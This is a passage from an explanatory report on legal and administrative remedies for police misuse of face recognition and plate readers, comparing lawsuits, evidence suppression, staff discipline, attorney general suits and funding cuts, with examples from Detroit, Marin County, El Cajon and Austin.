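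An officer in Evansville, Indiana, did face discipline in 2024. The police chief was reviewing his department's use of Clearview before renewing the contract when he noticed that the officer had run an unusual number of searches. Many were of people's social media pictures and had nothing to do with the case numbers the officer had entered. The chief recommended dismissal, and the officer resigned. He had been searching for his own purposes, though, and a department has much less reason to punish a detective who breaks a ban to solve a stabbing.

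State attorneys general have more lawyers and do not need to find a victim before they sue. They can ask for an order that covers a whole department, but the people affected get no compensation unless the law provides for it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the city of El Cajon in October 2025 for sharing plate-reader data with police in other states, under the same statute the Marin residents used. No attorney general appears to have sued a police department over a ban on face recognition. Attorneys general work closely with the police on prosecutions, which may make some of them reluctant to sue.

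The last remedy is to cut off funding, which gives the funder leverage but requires it to learn of the breach. The moratorium bill in Congress would use federal grants in this way, but it has not passed, and no agency appears to have lost a grant over an illegal face search. More simply, councils can stop paying for the equipment. Austin let its contract for number-plate readers lapse in 2025 after residents objected to the programme. This does not stop a neighbouring force from running a search as a favour.

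| Remedy | Who must learn of the breach first | What they gain | Known use against a public agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuit | The person affected, or a group allowed to sue | A court order, legal fees and sometimes damages | Detroit, Houlton and Marin County settled; San Francisco's case was apparently undecided |
| Suppression of evidence | The defendant | A weaker case against them | Cleveland, where prosecutors appealed |
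| Staff discipline | The department | Control over its staff | An officer in Evansville resigned |
| Suit by an attorney general | The attorney general | An order covering the whole department | El Cajon, over plate data |
| Loss of funds | Whoever pays | Leverage over the agency | Austin's plate readers, but no known case over face recognition |

### Which remedies have changed conduct

The clearest changes came from lawsuits that ended with a specific promise. Detroit's police changed how they apply for warrants, Marin's sheriff agreed to stop sending data out of the state, and Houlton gave up its system. A French court achieved a similar result by ordering Moirans to stop using its video search software. In each case someone already had proof, and the agency could comply by stopping one identifiable practice.

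The size of fines or damages seems to have mattered less. Clearview has ignored fines of tens of millions of euros, while Marin's sheriff changed his practice without paying damages to anyone he had tracked. Fines have worked better against companies that run shops, such as Mercadona, although Mercadona had ended its pilot before it paid its fine.

Publicity may explain some of the effects credited to the law. The pause in New Orleans's live alerts came while reporters were asking questions, before any court or regulator had acted. An enforceable order might also have prevented officers' later emails to Project NOLA, or at least made them punishable.

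A federal court can enforce Detroit's settlement for four years, until mid-2028. After that, the police department could loosen its rules unless Michigan's legislature or the city council has made them law.
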